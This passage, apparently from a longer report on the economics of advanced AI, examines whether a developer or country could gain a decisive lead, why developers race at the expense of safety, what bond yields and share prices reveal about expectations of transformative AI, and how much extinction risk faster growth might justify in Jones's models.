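Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a clever team with better tools doesn't automatically pull far ahead of everyone else, but weaker evidence about a team whose tools do most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate a loop gain of 0.56 for recent AI, and the gain from the tools of 1968 must have been far below 1. If the gain goes above 1 at one developer, Engelbart's case is no longer much of a guide. However, several AI companies now work with similar methods and chips, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to one of a lone team with a secret.

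### Decisive advantages

Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other strengths "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A leader could have this advantage and choose not to use it. The most obvious route to domination is military. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economic route, in which the leader attacks nobody but grows until it makes up almost the whole world economy.

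Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn output into more workers, which produce more output. In the essay's simplest model, growth then follows the power law with p = 2, so larger economies grow proportionally faster. If one economy starts at 51 and another at 49, a difference of about four percent, the second will have grown only about 25-fold by the time the first becomes infinite.

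Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade grow together. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would bring the United States' share to about 70 percent.

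Forethought worries most about the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology, since imitating a technology is easier than discovering it. The leader could try to keep its technology at home, but its own companies would want to sell abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. American AI might then tell German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, leaving the robots in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

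A single company would find this harder. Forethought supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it, the company would have to double this stock every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AI reaches human level, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion after nine months. According to a later note to the essay, the company's success is more plausible because it would start with the much stronger AI that exists after a software explosion.

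A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it can be captured only in space. A country that produced 90 percent of world output, and claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources while it had that lead, would stay ahead after everyone else had caught up in technology.

### When a lead compounds and when it erodes

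Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, treats the same problem as a contest between feedback and catching up. The model compares two economies, a leader and a follower. Let x be the gap in the quality of their AI and z the gap in how widely they use it, both on a logarithmic scale. When both have enough hardware and the initial head start is over,

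dx/dt = bz − mx and dz/dt = cx − nz.

Wider use produces experience that improves the AI, with strength b, and better AI is worth using more widely, with strength c. Imitation by rivals closes the quality gap at rate m, and the gap in use closes at rate n. If m is 0.14 per year, imitation alone would halve the quality gap in about five years. When m and n are positive, the lead fades if bc is less than mn and compounds if bc is greater.

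Suppose both gaps would close at 20 percent a year on their own, so that mn is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, the feedback bc is 0.01, which is less than mn, and the two economies converge. If both are 0.3, the feedback is 0.09, which is more than mn, and the gap grows without limit even though the follower copies as fast as before. So a lead can become decisive without an intelligence explosion. In this model, an explosion means that m is negative, so better AI widens its own lead and the gap always grows.

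A shortage of chips slows the leader at first, but it can protect the leader later if a richer economy can buy new chips faster than a poorer one.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The leader and follower returned to parity in about 20 percent of them regardless of the head start's length, so length had almost no effect on whether the lead compounded. It had more effect on how large the lead became. When investment responded quickly, the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 46 percent of the simulations with the shortest head start and 62 percent of those with the longest. Of all the simulations that reached this hundredfold gap, 96 percent included an intelligence explosion.

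These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Five eighths of the range for m is negative, which builds an intelligence explosion into most of the simulations. Even in the simulations without one, the feedback is usually the larger term, because bc averages 0.25 and mn never exceeds about 0.11. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and never gets out of control.

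The results on intervention depend less on how common intelligence explosions are. They matter because a lead is worth more if rivals can't undo it after they notice it. Sytsma let the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and supplies once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without an explosion, but in only 12 percent of cases with one.

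### What shrinks a lead

Leads in AI have so far been short. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later. Forethought notes that DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques, and that even OpenAI's announcement, which included a graph of performance rising with computing, made similar systems much easier to build. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer six months ahead has about three times as much of it as its rival.

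The ranking of companies has also changed. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than OpenAI's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an early lead in this market tends to grow. But all these comparisons come from a period when AI did little of the research, and they leave out anything developers have not made public.

If a rival can reproduce every advance after two months, the leader can never be more than two months ahead. But a two-month lead is worth more when research is faster, so advances would have to leak sooner to keep the developers equally close in capability.

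A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AIs replaced the human researchers, since no humans would know the secrets. Even a small country could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But a developer that wants to earn money from its AI has to let outsiders use it, and rivals can train their own models on its answers. The developer may therefore have to choose between selling access and protecting its lead.

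Rivals can also find the same idea on their own. Suppose each laboratory takes ten months on average to make a discovery, and has the same chance of success each month until it does. With two laboratories, the first to succeed stays ahead for ten months on average. With ten, the first discovery comes after about one month and the second about five weeks later.

Hardware can also bring rivals level if they are all waiting for the same generation of chips. A hardware overhang favours whoever finds the missing idea first, but only until the idea leaks. A leader whose software is 1.41 times as efficient as its rival's, but who has half as many chips, can do about 71 percent as much AI research as the rival.

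### Why developers race

Several models relate the prize for winning to the care that developers take. The simplest is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

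Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But lowering safety also adds a risk ε of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The expected gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the team chooses full safety. More teams (higher n), more enmity (higher e) and a smaller role for skill (lower μ) all reduce safety.

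Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to cut corners on safety. This is an argument against publishing detailed measurements of each laboratory's progress, although such measurements may help governments regulate the laboratories.

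The speed of AI improvement enters the model through enmity, e. If AI improves slowly, coming second is a disappointment, but if the winner can outgrow everyone, a rival's success may seem nearly as bad as a disaster, and e approaches 1. When teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, two teams with μ = 1 are completely safe at e = 0.5 and have an even chance of disaster at e = 1.

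*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. A company can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

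Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), an article from the authors' university, that a catastrophe hurts a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. In an invented example, AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of two companies 1,000, and otherwise brings the winner 100. The expected value for the winner is 80 − 200, or −120. A company that drops out still loses 200 on average, because its rival goes ahead. If it stays in with an even chance of winning, it loses only 160 on average. Both companies therefore stay in, although both would be better off if neither built AGI.

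The loss of 200 appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to two countries. The loss cancels out only if the rival would finish anyway with an equally dangerous system. If the company's withdrawal gave the rival time to lower the risk from 20 to 15 percent, the loss would fall to 150 and dropping out would be the better choice.

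In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources help companies reach AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the size of the market. Below a critical size, extra resources can make AGI safer because companies devote some of them to safety. Restricting chips could therefore increase the danger when there are few developers.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) simplifies the problem to two countries, one of which will certainly build AGI first. The first country receives a benefit A, and the second receives a benefit B by adopting the first's technology. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of rushing, both tend to rush. If technology spreads easily, B is close to A, so the advantage of being first is smaller.

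Critics dispute this account of the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing may bring less than its supporters expect, and that it makes the opponent more likely to race too. If each side is willing to hold back as long as the other does, the obstacle is a lack of trust, which inspections could remove.

### Private and social value

A developer that overtakes a rival gains all the profit from finishing first, but much of that gain is the rival's loss. Suppose an AI system is worth $2 trillion a year to society and $4 trillion in total profit to whoever finishes first. A company that is three months behind can spend an extra $500 billion to finish one month ahead of its rival. It gains $3.5 trillion after costs, and the rival loses $4 trillion. Society gets the system a month earlier, which is worth about $170 billion, less than the $500 billion spent. If the rush also adds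 half a percentage point to the chance of losing benefits worth $100 trillion, society bears an additional expected loss of $500 billion.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much this competition for the prize might speed up an intelligence explosion. In the model, three laboratories start with AI that can automate the programming side of AI research. They choose how much of their computing power to spend on making it more capable, until it surpasses human scientists in every field. A slower pace gives safety research more time. If the laboratories race, they reach that point in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule set one pace for all three to maximize their joint payoff, the period would lengthen to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

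The difference comes from what each laboratory counts when it considers waiting a month. If all three wait, they lose only a month's interest, so waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the total danger (the monthly risks added up) by more than 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory that waits alone still loses its full month's interest but removes only a third of the danger, which raises the threshold to 0.75 points. Its chance of winning the prize also falls, which raises the threshold further, to 8.3 points.

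Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose that speed. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, not how strong it is. If the race carried a 25 percent risk instead, competition would explain about 44 percent of the difference on average, rather than 65 percent. The slow pace may not be best for society, since Gan leaves out the benefits to customers, and an earlier date can matter a great deal to people alive now.

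The private value of a lead can also be too small, because when an invention leaks, rivals and customers benefit and the inventor loses part of the reward. In most industries this raises the worry that companies do too little research, but in Gan's model it can be an advantage. If every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead of the others, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals.

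A company with a decisive advantage may keep control permanently. It could then be worth far more to society than to its shareholders if it is careful, and far less if it is power-hungry.

A lead also gives its owner time to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them, up to full safety. With an enmity of 1, the leading team's AI has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster if the lead is 0.3, and no chance if the lead is 1. This is a drawback of a transition in which hardware determines the date, since rivals that arrive close together risk losing if they wait.

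## What financial prices say about the value of AI

Investors back their estimates of what AI is worth with real money, so financial prices ought to be a useful check on forecasts and models. The trouble begins with the standard formula for valuing a company:

V = C/(d − g).

Here C is the cash the company will pay its owners next year, g is the yearly growth rate of that cash, and d is the discount rate, the yearly return investors demand. The formula adds up all future payments, each discounted to today. Each discounted payment is (1 + g)/(1 + d) times the one before, so the total is finite only if g is below d. With C at $50 billion and d at 10 percent, the value depends on growth as follows.

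| Growth (g) | Value (V) |
|---|---|
| 5% | $1 trillion |
| 9% | $5 trillion |
| 9.9% | $50 trillion |
| 10% or more | no finite value |

At a 10 percent discount rate, raising a company's assumed permanent growth rate from 9 to 9.9 percent multiplies its estimated value by ten, and nobody can forecast that growth rate to within a percentage point.

David Durand described the problem in his 1957 paper "Growth Stocks and the Petersburg Paradox". If growth is both fast and lasting, the formula gives an infinite value, much as the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble, has an infinite expected payoff. The paper concluded that the problem "offers no great hope of a satisfactory solution" (quoted in Graham 1957).

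Analysts usually avoid an infinite value by assuming that fast growth ends. If the company's cash grows at 20 percent a year for ten years and at 4 percent ever after, the company is worth about $2.4 trillion. If the fast growth lasts 20 years, it is worth about $6.5 trillion. Allowing for failure also lowers the value. At 9 percent growth, a 5 percent chance each year that the company collapses cuts the $5 trillion to about $740 billion. These estimates depend on guesses about how long fast growth will last and how likely the company is to collapse.

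The usual reason for assuming that fast growth will end, according to the investment firm QV Investors, is that a very large business can't grow much faster than the economy for long. Suppose world output starts at $100 trillion and grows at 3 percent a year. If a company pays its owners $50 billion a year and that amount grows at 9.9 percent a year, the payments would exceed all of world output after about 120 years. Roughly nine-tenths of the company's $50 trillion valuation comes from payments after that date.

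An intelligence explosion could undermine this argument, because the economy might grow at 30 percent a year. But investors would then stop discounting at 10 percent, which is why some economists look for signs of AI in interest rates.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected transformative AI would push up real interest rates (rates after inflation) whether they expected it to go well or badly. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Either way there is less money to lend, and borrowers have to pay more for it. In the simplest version,

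real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (multiplier × growth rate).

The multiplier measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1 percent and a multiplier of 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI that goes well, gives 31 percent.

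This also changes the valuation formula, since d now rises with g. If we ignore risk and assume a company grows exactly as fast as the economy, a multiplier of 1 makes d − g one percentage point at either growth rate, so the explosion doesn't affect the ratio of the price to next year's cash. With a multiplier of 2, d − g rises from 3 points to 31 and that ratio falls by about 90 percent, so faster growth can lower share prices.

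Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using yields on inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates from 0.2 to 1. If that relationship held up to 30 percent growth, rates would rise by about 15 points, but the data cover only much lower growth rates. Expected growth also accounted for no more than a tenth of the changes in rates.

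The evidence about extinction is thinner and comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but they are only indirect evidence of how extinction risk would affect the world bond market.

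In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculated what interest rates would be if investors believed particular forecasts about transformative AI. They took the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates, which gave it a 2 to 4 percent chance of arriving each year, and added a 15 percent chance that it would cause extinction if it came. In their model, this gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent with no prospect of such AI. A 50 percent chance of arrival within five years would have added 13 percentage points. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent. They concluded that either transformative AI was not close or investors were making an enormous mistake.

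Rates have risen since then. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thought most of the rise came from the fight against inflation, and that borrowing to build data centers was probably adding to it. A rate of 2.75 percent suggests that investors do not confidently expect growth of 30 percent a year in the next decade or two. But Halperin conceded that growth of 5 percent a year, which would be astounding, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

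Low interest rates are not evidence against an AI that only doubles the economy's growth rate, and the developer of such an AI would still be immensely valuable. We also can't tell from interest rates whether investors expect AI to be good, because the best and worst possible systems would have nearly the same effect on bonds. In the forum post's model, raising the chance that the AI is fatal from 0 to 100 percent moves the interest rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

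Other models differ even on whether the prospect of advanced AI raises or lowers interest rates. Uncertainty can lower rates, because people who fear a bad outcome save more and want safe assets. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), uses a different model, in which households race to accumulate wealth before the AI arrives and drive interest rates up.

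### Bond yields around new models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how bonds respond to AI news. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They followed the yields on US government bonds for up to 30 trading days on either side of each release. Because many releases were close together, especially in 2025, they used a regression that allows several releases to affect the same day. To see how much of the movement in yields could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

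Yields fell around the release of impressive new models, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the simple argument about growth and interest rates were right. The fall began before the release date, perhaps because outsiders often test models early.

Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved closer or further away around the time of the release. It moved closer for 17 releases and further away for the other 13. The table shows roughly how often random dates would produce changes as large as the real ones, after a correction for testing many bonds at once.

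| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% |
| 17 "faster" releases | 0.7% | 4% |
| 13 "slower" releases | 98% | 74% |

A more demanding test, which shifts the bond data in time instead of drawing random dates, gives 3 and 12 percent for the "faster" releases. Leaving out any single release changes the result little, but leaving out certain pairs or trios makes it statistically insignificant. The effect over the shorter window is probably real, but 30 dates is a small sample.

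The fall in yields around AI releases is hard to interpret. In a standard model with one representative investor, lower yields mean investors expect slower growth or see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty. To explain the fall, the average release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 or 2.9 points, respectively. It seems unlikely that three years of rapid progress in AI persuaded investors to expect annual growth to be 1.5 points lower.

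Extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation either, because ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked bonds at long maturities. If money becomes worthless, both kinds of bond become worthless, so a change in that risk should move the prices of two bonds that mature on the same day by the same proportion.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss three other explanations:

- **Unequal gains.** AI enriches people who own shares, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to lose income. Yields can then fall even though total growth speeds up, as in Maresca's 2026 model.
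- **More saving.** The gains go to wealthy households, which save a larger part of their income and put some of it into bonds.
- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth would improve the US government's finances. But the price of insurance against an American default hardly moved around the releases.

They also cite work by Daniel Björkegren, who found that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open-weight ones. That would fit the explanation based on unequal gains, since a developer keeps less of the profit from a model it gives away. None of the explanations accounts for the fact that yields did not rise after "slower" releases. Those releases may not really have been bad news. On average, forecasters' probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose slightly around them too, though nearly all of that increase came from 2022 and 2023.

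The study is good evidence that bond investors treat new models as news about the whole economy. But it can't be used to estimate the value of AI, because the same fall in yields is consistent with investors expecting either more growth or less.

### Can anyone profit from being right?

Prices reflect investors' expectations only if investors trade on them, and critics object that people who expect transformative AI have no reason to do so. By the time their bet paid off, money would be worthless to them, because everyone would be either dead or extremely rich. A sensible believer would spend more and save less instead, but no one person can spend enough to move world interest rates. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* adds that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 percent or 10 percent.

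Chow and colleagues answer that a bet on interest rates pays off when other investors change their minds, which could be years before the AI arrives. If real rates rose by three percentage points, a fund holding long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60 percent of its value. Anyone who had bet against the fund could spend the profit while money was still useful.

People who think AI may soon cause extinction can also benefit from borrowing. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and the interest rate is zero. Someone who borrows $10 today repays $5 on average, and the loan stays attractive until the rate reaches 100 percent. The borrower benefits even if other investors never come to agree.

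Whether investors can profit by betting against bonds depends on the speed of the transition, because they need time to spend their gains after other investors catch on and before money stops mattering. A transition lasting several years would leave plenty of time, but an intelligence explosion lasting a few weeks might leave none. Bond prices are therefore least informative about the scenarios in which the first system would matter most. Borrowing to spend now avoids this problem, but lenders want income or collateral, and a small number of people who expect transformative AI can't borrow enough to change the market interest rate.

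### One price, many forecasts

A share price looks like a more direct measure of what a developer is worth. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. Its closing share price on the first day of trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If investors care only about the average outcome and we ignore discounting, each row of this table justifies that price.

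| More likely outcome | Less likely outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be worth $1.75 trillion | none | $1.75 trillion |
| 90% chance of $1 trillion | 10% chance of $8.5 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| 99% chance of $1 trillion | 1% chance of $76 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| 99% chance of nothing | 1% chance of $175 trillion | $1.75 trillion |

An investor who thinks Anthropic will become a large, ordinary software company can pay the same price for its shares as one who thinks it will probably fail but has a small chance of owning much of the future economy. Option prices could in principle distinguish these views, since the right to buy shares at twenty times today's price is worth something only if the shares might rise above that price. But exchange-traded options typically expire within about three years, which may be too soon for such a rise.

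The price also leaves out nearly all the harm from a disaster. Suppose a company will be worth $2.2 trillion if its AI works, and there is a 20 percent chance that the AI kills everyone. Its shares are then worth about $1.75 trillion in total, the same as if there were a 20 percent chance of an ordinary bankruptcy. Shareholders can't lose more than they put in, so a company can have a high share price even if its value to the world is hugely negative.

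Chow and colleagues give further reasons to distrust share prices as a forecast of AI. A successful developer may have promised its profits to others, or a government may seize them. The successful company may also not be publicly traded. Anthropic's listing weakens only this last reason. The prices of land and raw materials are also an imperfect guide. AI can't replace these resources as it replaces labor, but their prices also depend on interest rates and the chance of extinction.

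### AI shares as insurance

Investors may also pay more for a share than its average payoff justifies if it pays off when they need money most. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies this idea to people who fear that AI will take their income. The paper is also an example of automated research. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and most of one appendix. An AI system using Anthropic's Claude generated the rest from Chen's outline, and Chen chose the best of five drafts and corrected a handful of errors.

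In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity" that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less. It can't buy the founders' stakes and other private holdings that gain the most, but it can buy listed AI shares, whose dividends grow 3.2-fold in a singularity, compared with 1.2-fold for other shares. Because the household is quite averse to risk, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to it after the loss as before.

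If the chance of a singularity were 1 percent each year, AI shares would cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares 13.3 times. At 0.1 percent, the multiples would be 10.4 and 9.8. The risk of extinction narrows the gap, because the insurance AI shares provide is worthless to investors who don't survive. If a fifth of singularities killed everyone, AI shares would cost 20.5 times their dividend instead of 26.5.

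A high price for AI shares would then partly reflect people's fear of being displaced by AI. A government could lower the price by promising to compensate the people AI displaces, even if the technology stayed the same.

Durand's problem returns in a more extreme version of the model, where the singularity multiplies total consumption by ten but cuts the household's share to a twentieth, halving the household's consumption. Even if the yearly chance of a singularity is only half a percent, AI stocks then have no finite price, because the household wants the insurance they provide so badly. Nobody would pay an infinite price, so this is a sign that the model has stopped working. It does show that a small chance of a large enough upheaval can dominate a valuation even when every growth rate is modest in ordinary years.

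Chen's numbers are illustrative, and Chen doesn't measure how much of the price of AI shares comes from this motive. Technology shares have done much better than the wider market since 2015, which is consistent with the model, but this is partly because their earnings grew. There is also mild evidence against the idea. If investors held AI shares as insurance, news of faster progress should make the insurance more valuable, yet Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia when new models came out, whether the news pointed to faster or slower progress. But share prices are noisy, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

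### OpenAI's limit on returns

At least one developer's contracts allowed for the chance of almost unlimited profit. In March 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a company to raise the billions of dollars it needed for computing. OpenAI (2019) announced that the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and that it expected lower limits in later rounds. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. If it succeeded, OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. It had no firm plan for making money, and hoped to work that out only after building safe AGI.

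The forum post *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* calculates that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its later valuation of $300 billion would already have brought the first investors to their limit of a hundredfold return. This ignores the dilution of their stakes by later investors. OpenAI gave up the limit in 2025, when it moved to ordinary shares.

The announcement shows what OpenAI hoped for, but a company raising money has reason to sound hopeful, so the investors' side of the deal is more informative. A venture with a 50 percent chance of returning three times the investment and one with a 0.1 percent chance of returning 1,500 times both return 1.5 times the investment on average. If returns are capped at 100 times the investment, the first venture's average stays the same, but the second's falls to a tenth of the investment.

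So people who invested in OpenAI for profit in 2019 must have seen enough value in outcomes below the limit to justify investing. Some may have had other motives, since one investor was Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. If OpenAI had sold limited and unlimited shares side by side, the price difference would have shown how much investors would pay for the enormous outcomes alone.

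## What faster growth is worth to people

An extra thousand dollars does far more for a poor person than for a rich one. Someone who cares about how well people live therefore can't value the second trillion dollars as highly as the first, although an investor who cares only about money would. Whether a small chance of an intelligence explosion dominates an estimate of what AI is worth depends largely on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer.

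Suppose that over the next 50 years there is a 90 percent chance that consumption per person grows by 3 percent a year, a 9 percent chance that it grows by 10 percent a year, and a 1 percent chance that it grows by 30 percent a year. In the table, growth compounds continuously and today's consumption is set to 1. The last three columns show each scenario's share of the expected gain under three ways of valuing consumption, c.

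| Growth | Chance | Consumption after 50 years | Share if value is c | Share if value is log c | Share if value is 1 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | 4.5 | 0.01% | 69% | 88% |
| 10% | 9% | 148 | 0.04% | 23% | 11% |
| 30% | 1% | 3.3 million | 99.95% | 8% | 1% |

If value is proportional to consumption, the 1 percent scenario accounts for almost all of the expected gain, and doubling its probability doubles that gain. If the extra percentage point comes out of the 3 percent scenario, the same change adds 7 percent to the expected gain when value is log c and 0.3 percent when it is 1 − 1/c. Whether an explosion has a 1 or a 2 percent chance therefore matters much only if value is proportional to consumption.

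### Risk aversion and the ceiling on utility

All three measures belong to a family that economists call constant-relative-risk-aversion (CRRA) utility:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ is 1.

Here u is the well-being a person gets from a year of consumption c, and ū is a constant that sets how good life is compared with death, which counts as zero. The number γ determines how fast extra consumption loses its value. Each time consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if γ is 1 and by three quarters if γ is 2. If γ is zero, it doesn't fall at all. "Constant relative" means that rich and poor people would make the same choice about a gamble on a given percentage of their consumption. People with a γ of 1 are indifferent between taking and refusing an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption, while people with a γ of 2 would give up a fifth of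 their consumption to avoid that gamble.

When γ is 2, going from 1 to 2 units of consumption adds half a unit of utility, going from 2 to 4 adds a quarter, and going from 4 to 8 adds an eighth. However many doublings there are, together they add less than one unit. The total gain is also limited for any other γ above 1, so utility can approach ū but never exceed it.

Log utility has no upper limit, because every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 units, but it grows very slowly. The 3.3 million-fold increase in the table adds only 15 units, and adding 100 would require consumption to rise about 10^43-fold. This keeps the utility gain modest in most finite forecasts, but in a finite-time singularity log utility becomes infinite along with consumption.

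### How much risk growth can justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses these functions to ask how large a risk of extinction faster growth would justify. (This is the same Charles Jones whose model of research gives the formula for p.) In the simpler of two models, society can run an AI for T years. Each year of use raises consumption at rate g and carries a risk δ of killing everyone. A planner picks T in advance to maximize expected utility, and to keep things simple all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. The best choice is to run the AI until

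v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

In this formula, u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption, so v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. American regulators value a life at around $10 million, or about $250,000 for each year a 40-year-old has left. That is roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year, so v starts at 6.

Suppose g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent. Running the AI a little longer brings benefits worth 10 percent of consumption a year. It also brings a 1 percent yearly risk of losing lives worth six times consumption, which is an expected loss of 6 percent. The gamble is worth taking at first, but as people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption. The planner stops when this ratio, v, reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the benefit.

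With log utility, v rises from 6 to 10 only when log c rises by 4, which requires a 55-fold increase in consumption. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With a γ of 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 percent. The planner then stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4 percent risk of extinction.

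If δ is 2 percent instead, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so the planner never turns the AI on. With log utility, then, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction when the yearly risk is 1 percent but rejects the AI when it is 2 percent. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

Jones keeps growth at 10 percent in this model, but the formulas also show what happens if AI improves the economy faster. With δ still at 1 percent a year, the planner accepts these total risks:

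| Growth while the AI runs | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 55% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 61% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

Faster growth leads a planner with log utility to accept much more risk. With a γ of 2 or 3, it makes little difference at first, and as growth speeds up further the planner eventually accepts less risk, because at 100 percent growth people reach nearly all the well-being that consumption can bring in less than three years. These results assume that the danger depends on how long the AI runs. If it depends instead on how much the AI changes, so that tripling g also triples δ, then g/δ stays at 10 and the planner accepts the same total risk, but sooner.

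### Infinite consumption and longer lives

Jones's second model is a single decision to adopt AI for good or never. Adopting it carries a one-time risk of extinction, and the planner adds up the utility of everyone who will ever live, giving less weight to later years. Write D for the rate at which the future loses weight, which is impatience minus the birth rate plus the death rate. With today's consumption as 1 and γ above 1, total utility for each person now alive is

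U = ū/D − 1/((γ − 1)(D + (γ − 1)g)).

The planner adopts the AI if the risk is below 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

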